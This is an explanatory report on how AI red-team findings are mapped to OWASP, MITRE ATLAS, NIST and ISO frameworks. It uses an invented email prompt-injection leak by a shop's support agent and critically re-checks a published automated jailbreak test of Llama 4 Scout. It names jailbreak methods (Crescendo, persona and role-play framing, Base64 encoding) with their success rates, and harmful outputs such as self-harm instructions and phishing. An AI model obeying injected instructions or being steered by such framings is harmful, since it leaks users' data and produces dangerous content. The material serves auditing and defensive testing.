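# Mapping AI red-team findings to security and compliance standards

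## What it means to map a red-team finding to a framework

AI red teaming is the adversarial testing of an AI model or system to find security or safety failures. The testers, called the red team, write inputs meant to make the system leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful text, and record what happens. The practice grew out of red teaming in computer security, where testers break into a network with its owner's consent. A finding is one recorded result of an AI red-team test, with the attack, the system's response and a severity.

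Red-team reports increasingly link each finding to an entry in an outside document, such as a public list of AI vulnerabilities, a government's risk guidance, an international standard or a law. These documents are loosely called "frameworks", and a framework mapping is the stated link between a finding or test and an entry in one of them. Mappings mainly serve people who did not see the test, such as a customer's security department, an auditor or a regulator. Some vendors now add them automatically. *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, which announces such a feature from the security-testing company HackerOne, describes a validated finding as carrying "its full compliance lineage". How much a mapping means depends on what the finding records, what kind of document it is mapped to, and what an auditor could do with the two together.

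### What the red team records

Definitions of red teaming vary. Ofcom's *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, a paper from the UK's communications regulator, describes testers who attack a model with many different prompts to learn whether it produces harmful content. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) describes a broader test of how well an organisation's countermeasures and response arrangements withstand an attacker. The difference matters to an auditor because both kinds of exercise produce findings about a model's output, but the Japanese kind also produces findings about controls, the measures an organisation takes to reduce risk and an auditor can check.

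Methods also vary, from experts who improvise for days to software that fires thousands of stored attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation has blurred the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, and cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the view that red teaming is a "qualitative approach" that can lay the groundwork for quantitative evaluation. Standards bodies use the narrower term "testing", which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for auditing and certification, defines as determining a characteristic of an object according to a procedure. An expert who breaks the system by improvising has still produced a good finding, because others can try the attack themselves. But an auditor can conclude little when the same expert finds nothing, because the expert followed no procedure.

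The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show what a full record looks like. An online shop runs a customer-support agent, a language model that reads incoming email, looks up orders and writes replies. Testers hide an instruction in an otherwise ordinary customer email. This is prompt injection, in which input typed directly or hidden in material the system reads makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

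| Field | Entry for the support agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target and version | Support agent with read access to the order database; model version and system prompt on file |
| Attack | Instruction hidden in an incoming email |
| Response | Agent's reply discloses another customer's order record |
| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds if the reply contains any detail of an order that is not the sender's |
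| Attempts | 200, of which 12 succeeded (6%) |
| Severity | High |
| Fix | Filter that screens incoming email for hidden instructions |
| Retest | Same attack, 200 attempts, 0 successes |

The 2025 revision of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide includes an ordinary scenario in which a system leaks one member's confidential information in its answers to other members of the same organisation.

Existing tools keep some of these fields and drop others. For each finding, the software in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which attacks deployed agents automatically, stores a title, evidence, risk type, severity, remediation and the conversation turns that make up the evidence. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) stores a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the attack strategy and scoring method, and a link to the whole conversation. Either record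 lets an auditor see what happened. Neither tool's findings include how often the attack worked, although *Securing the AI Agent* counts the dialogues in the assessment as a whole. An agent that leaks once in 200 tries could therefore produce the same finding as one that leaks every time.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) asks for the missing figure and the conditions under which testers obtained it: the model configuration, the state of the system's memory and retrieved documents, and the permissions on its tools. Language models behave differently from run to run, so a count reported without these conditions becomes less useful over time. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts scored as successful, applies only to the session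 that produced it and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. They suggest repeating the session and treating the result as a rough estimate.

The scoring rule needs the same care. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that automated scans report many failed attacks as successful. It wants experts to check the candidates by hand and the report to explain why an attack was judged successful. In the invented example, a looser rule that counted any mention of another order number might have raised the number of successes from 12 to 30 without any change in the agent.

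An auditor needs to know how a finding's severity was set, because a rating of "high" may come from a formula, from a tester's judgement, or partly from the organisation under test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* computes severity from the score and the category of the attacker's goal. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* regards severity scoring as unresolved, since existing scales do not follow the path from an attacker's input through a model to a harm. It would add factors such as how much authority the agent has and whether anyone can undo its action. In the Japanese procedure, the red team describes the risk to the system, and the managers responsible for the system then write the final report with the business impact and the likelihood of attack.

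The instructions that the testers received also belong in the record. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the risk domain named in the instructions shifts what testers elicit by about as much as the choice of target model does. A report may therefore show few privacy failures because the agent is careful or because nobody told the testers to look for them.

In conventional security work, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), the red team has to demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for its importance, and the host organisation then has to work with the team on a remedy. The paper finds less of this commitment in AI red teaming. Published methods do include a repair step. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit security community, ends its eight phases with reporting and remediation, and OWASP's *AI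 security testing* adds a retest to validate the fix. The Japanese guide calls for complete logs for the same reason, so that testers can replay the original attack against the repaired system.

### Five kinds of framework

ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". This definition is useful for sorting frameworks, because some contain no requirements.

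Lists of risks or attack techniques, such as the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, describe what goes wrong or what attackers do. An entry such as "prompt injection" has a name, a definition and some advice, but it is not a requirement that a system could meet or breach. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls the OWASP list a ranking of vulnerabilities and recommends using it to devise risk and attack scenarios, which happens before testing rather than after.

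Voluntary risk guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, recommends measures that an organisation may adopt in full or in part. Not following it has consequences only where something else, such as a contract or statute, makes it binding.

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs a process, not for how well its products perform. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. A red-team finding is awkward to map to such a standard because it describes how a product behaved. The shop with the leaking agent might satisfy the standard quite well, since its process found the leak, repaired it and checked the repair, while a shop whose agent never leaked might have no real process.

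Certification schemes set out what an applicant must show to obtain a certificate, and how. In ISO/IEC's terms, a scheme describes the objects under assessment, identifies the requirements and provides the assessment method. One example is AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents. Schemes overlap with management system standards, because a scheme can use such a standard as its set of requirements, but the standard alone does not include a method for checking whether those requirements are met.

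Laws impose duties on whoever falls within their scope, and regulators and courts decide whether someone has broken them. A certificate does not settle that question. ISO/IEC state that the assurance a certificate conveys is not by itself a legal guarantee, and their vocabulary, which auditors and certifiers share, expressly leaves out the concept of compliance. The "compliance tags" that a testing platform puts on a finding therefore have no basis in that vocabulary.

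### What an auditor does with the record

An auditor collects information about an object, compares it with stated requirements and judges how far the object fulfils them. According to ISO/IEC, the requirements come first, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. In mapping, the red team usually finds a flaw first, and someone then looks for a framework entry that fits it. The finding may still be useful to an auditor, but it was not collected to test that requirement and may not address what is required.

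Audit evidence is the set of records an auditor relies on to decide whether an organisation or system meets a requirement. Before using a red-team report as evidence, the auditor has to check its scope, including whether the testers attacked the version that customers use or a staging copy with a different model and fewer permissions. The auditor also has to check whether the requirement concerns this agent, all of the shop's AI systems, or the shop itself, because even a thorough report on one agent is weak evidence about the other systems.

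The auditor also has to assess a control's design separately from its operation. The email filter is well designed if, when running as intended, it catches the hidden instructions that attackers are likely to send. It has operated effectively if it ran on all incoming mail from January to June and staff dealt with its alerts. The retest gives evidence about the design and about whether the filter worked that day. For the rest of the period, the auditor would use other records, such as the filter's logs, changes to its settings, and incident notes. Repeated red-team tests across the period would also help.

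Who ran the test also matters. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party when the provider of the object carries it out, or when an outside body does so on the provider's behalf and under its control, so hiring an outside red-team firm does not by itself make the test independent. Third-party assessment requires a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user.

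Audit, assurance, certification and accreditation are easy to confuse. Audit is the examination just described. Assurance is the loosest of the four terms. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat audits as one large element of assurance. For them, an audit looks at an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the processes that produced them, continues through the system's whole life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other authors use "audit" for the wider activity, and ISO/IEC's definition of audit also covers processes and management systems. The ISO/IEC definition is more useful for reading red-team reports, since many requirements concern processes. Certification is a third party's written statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. When the provider makes the statement itself,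 ISO/IEC call it a declaration. After certification, the certifier repeats the assessment at intervals, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent to certify or audit.

### Three claims behind a mapping

Someone who writes a framework entry beside a finding may be making any of three claims, and reports seldom make clear which.

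The weakest is a claim of type, that a finding belongs to a given category. Supporting it takes only the category's definition and an account of one successful attack. The support agent's finding could reasonably be labeled both prompt injection and disclosure of personal data, since the first caused the second. The claim can be wrong if the tester has misread the category, and it doesn't cover how often the attack works or whether anyone has fixed the system.

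A mapping can also claim that a test is evidence about a requirement. This kind of mapping needs a framework that sets requirements, so a list of risks won't do. The test must fall within the requirement's scope, and the mapping must specify whether the result counts for or against compliance, which is where most of the confusion arises. For example, the 12 disclosures in 200 attempts are evidence that the shop does not meet a requirement to keep customer data confidential. The same record is evidence that the shop meets a requirement to run adversarial tests on its AI systems and, together with the fix and the retest, that it meets a requirement to correct the failures it finds. A tag that only names the requirement leaves out these differences.

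*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* defines a finding as a record of a specific vulnerability or safety failure, and many reports do the same. But the evidence that a control works is in the attempts that failed, 188 in the original test and all 200 in the retest. An auditor who receives only the list of findings sees only where the control failed, and should ask for the complete logs.

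The strongest claim is that the organisation or system fulfils the requirement. Someone has to judge this against every part of the requirement and all the evidence, including evidence unrelated to red teaming. ISO/IEC separate the review of whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, the decision on whether the object has fulfilled the requirement, and the attestation, such as a certificate, that makes the conclusion public. The support agent's retest is far from enough to support a claim of fulfilment. It covers one attack, and even for that attack, 0 successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a small real success rate. More attempts of the same sort would not be enough either, because, as *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* puts it, an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

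Automatic mapping depends almost entirely on the type of weakness found. HackerOne describes a chain that runs from the attack technique to a class of weakness, and from there to entries in regulatory frameworks. Software can follow such a chain with a lookup table that uses only the class of weakness. The output is a label and a pointer to requirements. The test might be evidence for those requirements, but someone has to read them and check the scope first. For the support agent, the table would return the same entries whether the hidden instruction had worked once or 200 times.

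## OWASP and MITRE ATLAS labels: an automated test of Llama 4 Scout

Products from two security companies, Dreadnode and HackerOne, automatically map findings to three public catalogues: OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and MITRE ATLAS. None of these sets a pass mark, a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate, so a correct label doesn't show whether the system is safe enough. Dreadnode has published a test of Llama 4 Scout, a language model from Meta, in enough detail for readers to check the labels and numbers.

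### The two OWASP lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open-source community within OWASP, maintains both lists. It started the LLM list in 2023. OWASP (2024) published the 2025 edition in November 2024, and OWASP (2026) released the current 2026 edition on 3 August 2026. An entry's number combines its rank with the edition year, so LLM01:2026, prompt injection, is the top risk in the 2026 list.

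Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article from a company that sells red-teaming software, explains how the OWASP project produced its new ranking. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incident record counted for a quarter of the ranking and a community vote for the other three quarters. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would drop out of the top ten. The project's leaders think this is because defenders work hard on it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. The rank mostly reflects what practitioners worry about in general, so an auditor shouldn't read a finding labeled LLM01 as worse than one labeled LLM07.

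Only the first two entries kept their 2025 numbers:

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 | LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised |
| LLM03 | LLM06 | Excessive Agency | The system has more functions, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
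| LLM04 | LLM03 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from outside is not what its supplier claims |
| LLM05 | LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts data that the system learns from or retrieves |
| LLM06 | LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, degrades the service or lets someone clone the model |
| LLM07 | LLM09 | Misinformation | Wrong output looks credible enough for a person or program to act on it |
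| LLM08 | LLM07 | Hidden Context Exposure (2025: System Prompt Leakage) | Outsiders extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden instructions |
| LLM09 | LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker exploits the similarity search that selects what the model reads |
| LLM10 | LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Another component uses the model's output without checking it |

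The label "LLM06" is now ambiguous without a year, because it meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. Respan advises testers to record the edition beside every label.

The agentic list, which OWASP announced in December 2025, has entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10 and covers risks such as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and failures that cascade from one agent to another. OWASP applies the LLM list when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list when the model takes actions, with tools it can call, memory that persists between sessions, and downstream effects. OWASP advises reading both lists because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them.

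The leak in the invented example, where an online shop's support agent revealed a customer's order, also fits several categories. A tester could file it under prompt injection, information disclosure, excessive agency (the agent could read every customer's orders) or, on the agentic list, tool misuse. Two testers could reasonably choose different labels for the same leak, so the count of findings in each category depends partly on who files them.

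OWASP intends the lists to raise awareness and set priorities. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends applying the LLM list to every LLM-powered system as part of risk assessment, during deployment rather than after launch. A separate OWASP document, the AI Security Verification Standard, provides detailed controls that auditors can check against the risks in both lists. OWASP is not a regulator or a standards body, but customers cite its documents in procurement questionnaires.

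The 2026 edition maps its entries to NIST's guidance, ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. In September, OWASP (2026) also promoted a separate crosswalk, a table that links entries in one framework to entries in another, for use with security and compliance frameworks. A toolmaker can therefore take part of its lookup table from OWASP.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation, and ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is its catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines a tactic as the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, a technique as a method for reaching that goal, and a sub-technique as a variation on the method. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defences against particular techniques, and case studies of real attacks.

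ATLAS technique numbers are not a ranking. AML.T0051 is LLM prompt injection. Its sub-technique .000 covers instructions the attacker types directly, and .001 covers instructions hidden in material the system reads. The support agent's finding is clearly AML.T0051.001, a more precise label than OWASP's LLM01, which covers both kinds.

ATLAS changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, among them Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes a new release every month, and a filter on the website separates emerging threats from mature ones. Published totals vary widely as a result. Vectra AI counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 release, while EC-Council,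 a training company, gives 16 tactics and 170 techniques. Some of the difference may come from counting sub-techniques. A report's claim to cover a share of ATLAS is hard to interpret without a version number.

According to a MITRE fact sheet, ATLAS is meant for informing analysts and developers about realistic threats, assessing threats, internal red teaming, understanding how attackers behave, and reporting new attacks. A red team can plan its tests by choosing the ATLAS techniques that a likely attacker would try against the system. ATLAS gives auditors no limit on how often a technique may succeed before the system counts as insecure.

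### What OWASP's manual asks of a report

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* (October 2026) uses the lists in a test procedure. OWASP emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft in more detail when OWASP opened it for public comment in July.

In the draft, mapping starts before any attack. Testers first chart every point where an outsider can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows and guardrails. They then compare the chart with known threat catalogues to decide what to test. For the shop, they would test for indirect prompt injection through incoming mail, excessive agency over the order database and improper output handling in outgoing replies. Unlike a list of findings, the plan also shows an auditor which categories the team meant to test, so a category with no findings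 can mean that the system withstood the attacks.

After the attacks, testers rate the severity of each finding on a consistent scale. The reporting phase calls for reproducible scoring, and the metrics NeuralTrust names include attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k. Recall is the share of real failures that the scoring method catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as failures. Pass@k is usually the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the shop's leak occurs in 6% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten emails has about a 46% chance of getting somebody else's order. The manual also calls for results that executives, engineers and compliance staff can each use.

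During remediation, the team pairs every confirmed exploit with a way to detect it and adds successful attacks to the automated tests that run whenever the software changes. Each later run produces a dated result for the same attack, which helps answer an auditor's question about how controls operate over time.

### The test of Llama 4 Scout

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, which three Dreadnode employees published in May 2026, presents a software agent that runs red-team tests from plain-language instructions. The paper includes the Llama test to show that the agent cuts the work from weeks to hours. The platform produces the mapping automatically, along with other outputs.

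The operator wrote no code. The agent took 68 goals, each a piece of harmful or biased content that the model should refuse to write, and chose the attacks itself. It used three methods:

- Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacker model writes variants of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and refines them;
- Graph of Attacks with Pruning, which refines prompts over a graph of earlier attempts;
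- Crescendo, which begins with a harmless conversation and escalates step by step.

Before a prompt reached Llama, the agent could also put it in a persona or "educational" frame, wrap it in role-play, translate it, encode it in Base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters), or leave it unchanged. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the attacker and judged the results.

The run produced 674 attacks, 7,727 trials and 573 findings in about three hours. Each attack is a search made up of about 11 trials on average, and each trial is a single attempt. The platform's success rate is therefore per search and can't be compared directly with the shop's 12 in 200, which is per attempt.

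The agent ran about two-thirds of the 1,020 possible combinations of 68 goals, three attack methods and five prompt treatments (counting no change as one). The paper does not list which combinations it skipped. An auditor would want that list because the agent chose the attacks, and the success rate depends on the mix. The authors acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choices with those of expert human testers.

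The highlighted findings include malicious code, a phishing email, self-harm instructions, a script for misleading voters about where to vote, and a job advertisement in gendered language. The paper maps the case study's findings to five tags:

| Tag | Where it comes from | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2025 | OWASP's LLM list | Prompt injection |
| AML.T0051.000 | ATLAS | Prompt injection that the attacker types directly |
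| AML.T0054 | ATLAS | Jailbreaking a language model |
| MEASURE 2.7 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The measurement of AI risk |
| INPUT_MANIPULATION | Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Inputs crafted to manipulate the model |

Four of the tags describe how the attacker got the content out of the model. The fifth refers to the security and resilience item in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. None of them describes the content itself. A compliance officer could not use the tags to separate the self-harm instructions, which could kill someone, from the job advertisement, which is a matter for the people who handle hiring and discrimination.

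The catalogues are part of the problem. OWASP built its LLM list for application security, and none of the ten entries is about self-harm or bias. ATLAS has a closer match in *External Harms* (AML.T0048), which covers attackers who use a system to cause harm outside it, including harm to users and to society. It would suit the self-harm and voter findings better than any of the five tags, at least when the person asking means to hurt others. It fits less well when people ask for self-harm instructions for themselves, because ATLAS assumes an adversary.

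The tags also have a scope problem, because the LLM list covers applications and the test setup is described as only a model on a hosting service. A company that builds on Llama 4 Scout may add its own filters, instructions and limits. The findings give such a company good reason to test its product, but they don't show how that product behaves.

### How the tags get there

According to *Compliance*, a page of Dreadnode's product documentation, each attack method comes with a preset list of framework entries, which the platform applies to every finding the method produces. The goal of the attack can change the list. For example, when a Tree of Attacks run aims to extract a system prompt, its findings get LLM07:2025 (System Prompt Leakage), the ATLAS tag for direct prompt injection, Google's input-manipulation tag and NIST's MEASURE function. The page also mentions "finding characteristics"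 as a factor, but its explanation and example are based on the attack and the goal.

Tags based on the attack and the goal are fixed before the model answers. They accurately record what the tester tried, but they don't show which control failed to stop the attack.

In the support agent example, three controls could have prevented the leak: a filter on incoming email, a database permission that limits the agent to the sender's own orders, and a check on outgoing replies. A preset tag would be "indirect prompt injection" whichever control was missing, so the shop couldn't use it to work out what to fix. The tag would also steer the shop towards the email filter, because the injection came in by email, although the database permission is probably the stronger fix. A filter has to recognise every new phrasing of an attack, while an agent without access to other customers' orders can't leak them.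 OWASP's advice on excessive agency, as Respan summarises it, also relies on permissions and trusted code for defence. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Steve Wilson, who founded it, recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

The same gap exists for Llama 4 Scout, though the possible controls are different. The model may have complied because its safety training was limited in other languages, because the training did not prepare it for role-play, or because nobody filtered its output. Persona framing and role-play succeeded every time and Base64 encoding succeeded 75% of the time, which suggests to the authors that the model has some resistance to encoded requests and little to invented personas. An engineer would learn more from these results than from the tags, which are identical for all of them.

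### Checking the 85%

The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, repeats that figure in its abstract and conclusion, and rates the overall risk as critical. The results table contains enough data to check the success rate.

Of the 674 attacks, 401 ended in a full jailbreak, 20 in partial compliance and 253 in a refusal. Full jailbreaks and partial compliance together make up 421 attacks, or 62.5%. The 85% figure comes from dividing the number of findings, 573, by the 674 attacks. The same table rates 152 of those findings as low severity. The other 421 (232 critical, 141 high and 48 medium) match the combined number of full jailbreaks and partial compliance results.

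The 85% success rate appears to include 152 attacks that the outcome table lists as refusals. The platform's severity rules may explain why. They class a compliance score from 0.3 up to 0.5, out of 1, as low severity. The success rate is 85% if it counts every attack that scores at least 0.3, and 62.5% if it counts only those that score at least 0.5. This explanation is inferred from the published tables and matches their counts exactly, but Dreadnode may have another.

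| What counts as a success | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack that produced a finding | 573 | 85.0% |
| Full jailbreak or partial compliance | 421 | 62.5% |
| Full jailbreak only | 401 | 59.5% |
| Finding with critical severity | 232 | 34.4% |

Llama 4 Scout is still easy to break at the corrected rate of 62.5%, so the paper's judgement that it has serious gaps holds. The correction matters more for the mapping, because a finding is supposed to record a failure and the model appears to have refused in more than a quarter of these. If those cases were tagged like the others, an auditor who counted findings under LLM01 would include 152 attacks that the model largely withstood. Because the tags are preset, the label doesn't show whether an attack succeeded.

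The paper describes 34.4% as the critical share "of findings", but that is the share of attacks, and the share of findings is 40.5%. The success rates for the separate methods are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 85%. The paper gives 100% for Crescendo, 100% for Graph of Attacks and 96% for Tree of Attacks, and no weighted average of those three can be 85%. The rates may count goals instead of attacks, with a goal counted as a success if any attack of that type achieves it. In that case, the 96% would be 65 of 68 goals, and the 100% for Crescendo would not mean that every Crescendo attack succeeded.

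Severity levels are also easy to misread, because they depend on the category of the goal as well as the score. The results table lists critical as 0.9 and above, but a bias finding can't be rated above high, so the gendered job advertisement was rated high despite scoring 1.0. The severity counts therefore combine how fully the model complied with how bad Dreadnode considers that type of content. An auditor whose organisation ranks discrimination higher would need to rate the bias findings again.

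All of these counts depend on the automated judge. The paper acknowledges that automated judges can hallucinate, overestimate severity and misclassify findings, and that they share the biases and failure modes of the models they evaluate. For example, a judge might score a response with safety disclaimers as a full jailbreak when the model complied only in part. The platform lets a person reclassify a finding and then recalculates the totals. The paper does not report how many of the 573 Llama findings a person checked. One person reading all of them within the three hours would have had about 19 seconds for each.

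An auditor could settle much of this by reading 50 of the 152 low-severity findings, to see whether they are refusals, and 50 of the jailbreaks, to get a rough error rate for the judge.

### Coverage percentages

The platform displays a coverage percentage for each framework beside the tags. Dreadnode defines coverage as the share of the framework's categories that the red team tested, and recommends more testing where it is low. The documentation gives an example of 17% coverage for the OWASP LLM Top 10, or 1 of 6 categories, but the same page lists all ten OWASP entries, and 1 of 10 would be 10%.

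The six are probably the OWASP categories that the platform can tag. The paper's description of the tags names six from the 2025 edition: LLM01, LLM02, LLM03, LLM06, LLM07 and LLM10. The software seems to divide by these six rather than by all ten in the framework. If so, a company could reach 100% without any test of data and model poisoning, improper output handling, vector and embedding weaknesses, or misinformation. Improper output handling is a real worry for the support agent, because its replies go straight to customers.

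The choice of denominator matters even more for ATLAS. The Llama test produced two ATLAS tags, which is two of the four techniques the paper names, two of the seven on the documentation page, or about 1% of the 170 that EC-Council counts. The 1% figure is the least useful because ATLAS also describes steps that a test of one model would never include. A percentage of ATLAS only makes sense against a list of techniques chosen for the system and written down before the attacks, which is when OWASP's manual places this step.

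The numerator is defined just as loosely. One attack can be enough to match a category, so hundreds of prompt injection attacks and a single attempt at system prompt leakage would count equally towards the percentage. The documentation also describes the percentage as a count of categories "tested", but the tags that mark those categories are attached to findings. If the platform counts only categories with findings, a robust system would show low coverage because its defences had worked, and the advice in the documentation would be to test more.

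This kind of test cannot properly cover some categories. Respan notes that a tester who can only talk to a system will learn little about supply chain risks or data and model poisoning, because testing those requires access to the build process, the model store and the route by which data enters. It recommends working through the list, naming the feature that makes each risk reachable, such as the retrieval system for vector weaknesses, and marking untested categories as untested instead of counting them as passes. Respan sells a competing product and has an interest in making this point, but an auditor can apply the advice to any tool's report. Dreadnode's paper acknowledges a related limit: new attacks keep appearing, so no fixed collection of methods, including its own 45 or more, can provide complete coverage.

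### Whether the names match the official lists

A lookup table can also contain plain errors, which every report the tool produces will then repeat. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* calls technique AML.T0049 "Supply Chain Compromise". The company's own documentation correctly calls it "Exploit Public-Facing Application", as MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* confirms. The technique concerns weaknesses in internet-facing software such as websites and databases, which has little to do with a compromised supplier.

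The documentation also mislabels AML.T0048, which is MITRE's number for external harms, as "Data Exfiltration". A bank that used the tag to show it had tested for data theft would be pointing its auditor to a technique about damage to users and the public.

Neither number appears among the five tags for Llama 4 Scout, so these mistakes don't affect the case study. They show that nobody had checked the whole table against the source, which an auditor can do in minutes by looking up each number in the official catalogue. The edition also needs checking. Dreadnode's tags refer to the 2025 OWASP list, which was current when the paper came out in May 2026, but four of the six entries in the paper have since moved to other numbers. The full tags include the year, so a reader can still find the right entries, but "LLM07" becomes ambiguous if somebody copies it into a spreadsheet without the year.

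### What the tags are good for

The tags let a security team sort hundreds of findings and pass each group to the people responsible, provided the groups mean something to them. The tags also expose gaps. All the Llama findings carry a single OWASP tag, so anyone can see that the test does not address system prompt leakage or excessive agency, whatever percentage the bar displays. An auditor who doubts a label can trace it back to the conversation and read what happened.

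Dreadnode's documentation suggests exporting the data as evidence of adversarial testing for the EU AI Act or NIST's framework. The export is sound evidence that a test took place against a named model, with the conversations on file. The paper's phrase for the tagged findings, "compliance-ready evidence", is an overstatement, because an auditor still has to read the requirement and decide whether the test falls within it.

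HackerOne's software, by contrast, maps only accepted findings. It classifies them with the 2025 LLM list and the agentic list, and its reports include views for NIST's framework and for ATLAS. A refusal should therefore rarely be mapped, and the label describes a weakness in the customer's system as well as the method of attack. The company also has a fair reason for using AI-specific lists. If a hidden instruction passes through several of an agent's tools before it does damage, a category made for web applications wouldn't show how the system failed. But a weakness class still doesn't identify the missing control, and HackerOne's announcement doesn't describe how anyone checks the mappings.

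HackerOne states that its mapping is not a regulatory certification and does not guarantee compliance. Dreadnode's page has no such caution and proposes using the data for "go/no-go" decisions, in which a model is not ready for production if important frameworks show low coverage or high success rates. It doesn't define "low" or "high", and neither OWASP nor MITRE supplies a number. A company using this approach has to set its own limits, preferably before it sees the results, and choose which attacks count as successes. With Llama 4 Scout, a limit of 70% would have stopped the release under one way of counting and allowed it under another.

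## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the legal defences tied to it

One of the five tags on the Llama 4 Scout findings, MEASURE 2.7, comes from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023. Unlike entries in the OWASP lists or ATLAS, most AI RMF entries describe something an organisation should do, such as testing a system's security and keeping the results, so a red-team report can be evidence that the organisation did it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as voluntary, but legislators in Colorado and Texas wrote it into legal defences, which gave companies a reason to keep mapped red-team records.

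### Four functions and 72 subcategories

The framework groups its entries under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles, training and culture across the organisation. Map covers what a system is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation will accept. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results, including whether to deploy the system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and 22 of the subcategories belong to Measure. In the label MEASURE 2.7, the 2 is the category and the 7 is the subcategory.

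Red teams mostly cite four subcategories of Measure:

| Subcategory | Outcome that NIST describes | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.6 | Regular evaluation for safety risks; the system is "demonstrated to be safe" and its remaining risk stays within the organisation's tolerance | The results, against the tolerance |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Security and resilience "are evaluated and documented" | Whether the evaluation took place, and its scope |
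| MEASURE 2.10 | Privacy risk "is examined and documented" | Whether the examination took place, and its scope |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented" | Whether the evaluation took place, and its scope |

Three of these concern whether the company did the work, so a documented test run counts in its favour even if it found many leaks. Only MEASURE 2.6 depends on the result. A successful jailbreak listed beside MEASURE 2.7 is therefore evidence that the company did the testing, not that it failed a requirement.

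Typing hostile prompts into a chat window tests only a small part of what MEASURE 2.7 covers. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces NIST's explanation, which defines a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events and degrade safely when necessary. The common security concerns it lists include adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data.

All four subcategories refer to risks "as identified in the map function", so the organisation is supposed to identify its risks before testing for them. Suppose the online shop never recorded that strangers' emails reach an agent with access to its order database. A test of that route would still be useful, but an auditor would have no recorded risk to compare the results with. The tolerance in MEASURE 2.6 also comes from Map, where MAP 1.5 covers how much risk the organisation decides to accept.

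NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organisations select the subcategories that suit them. It sets no pass mark for any subcategory. *Measure*, the testing chapter of NIST's companion Playbook, suggests that organisations define their own acceptable limits for a system's performance and plan what to do when the system exceeds them.

### Where a red-team record helps

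A good red-team record also supports some less obvious subcategories. The scoring rule and tool list belong under MEASURE 2.1, which covers documenting test sets, metrics and tools. Testing the configuration customers use supports MEASURE 2.3, which calls for conditions similar to deployment. A list of what the team did not test supports MEASURE 1.1, which covers documenting risks the organisation will not or cannot measure. The Playbook suggests justifying each omission, and a coverage percentage doesn't include those justifications.

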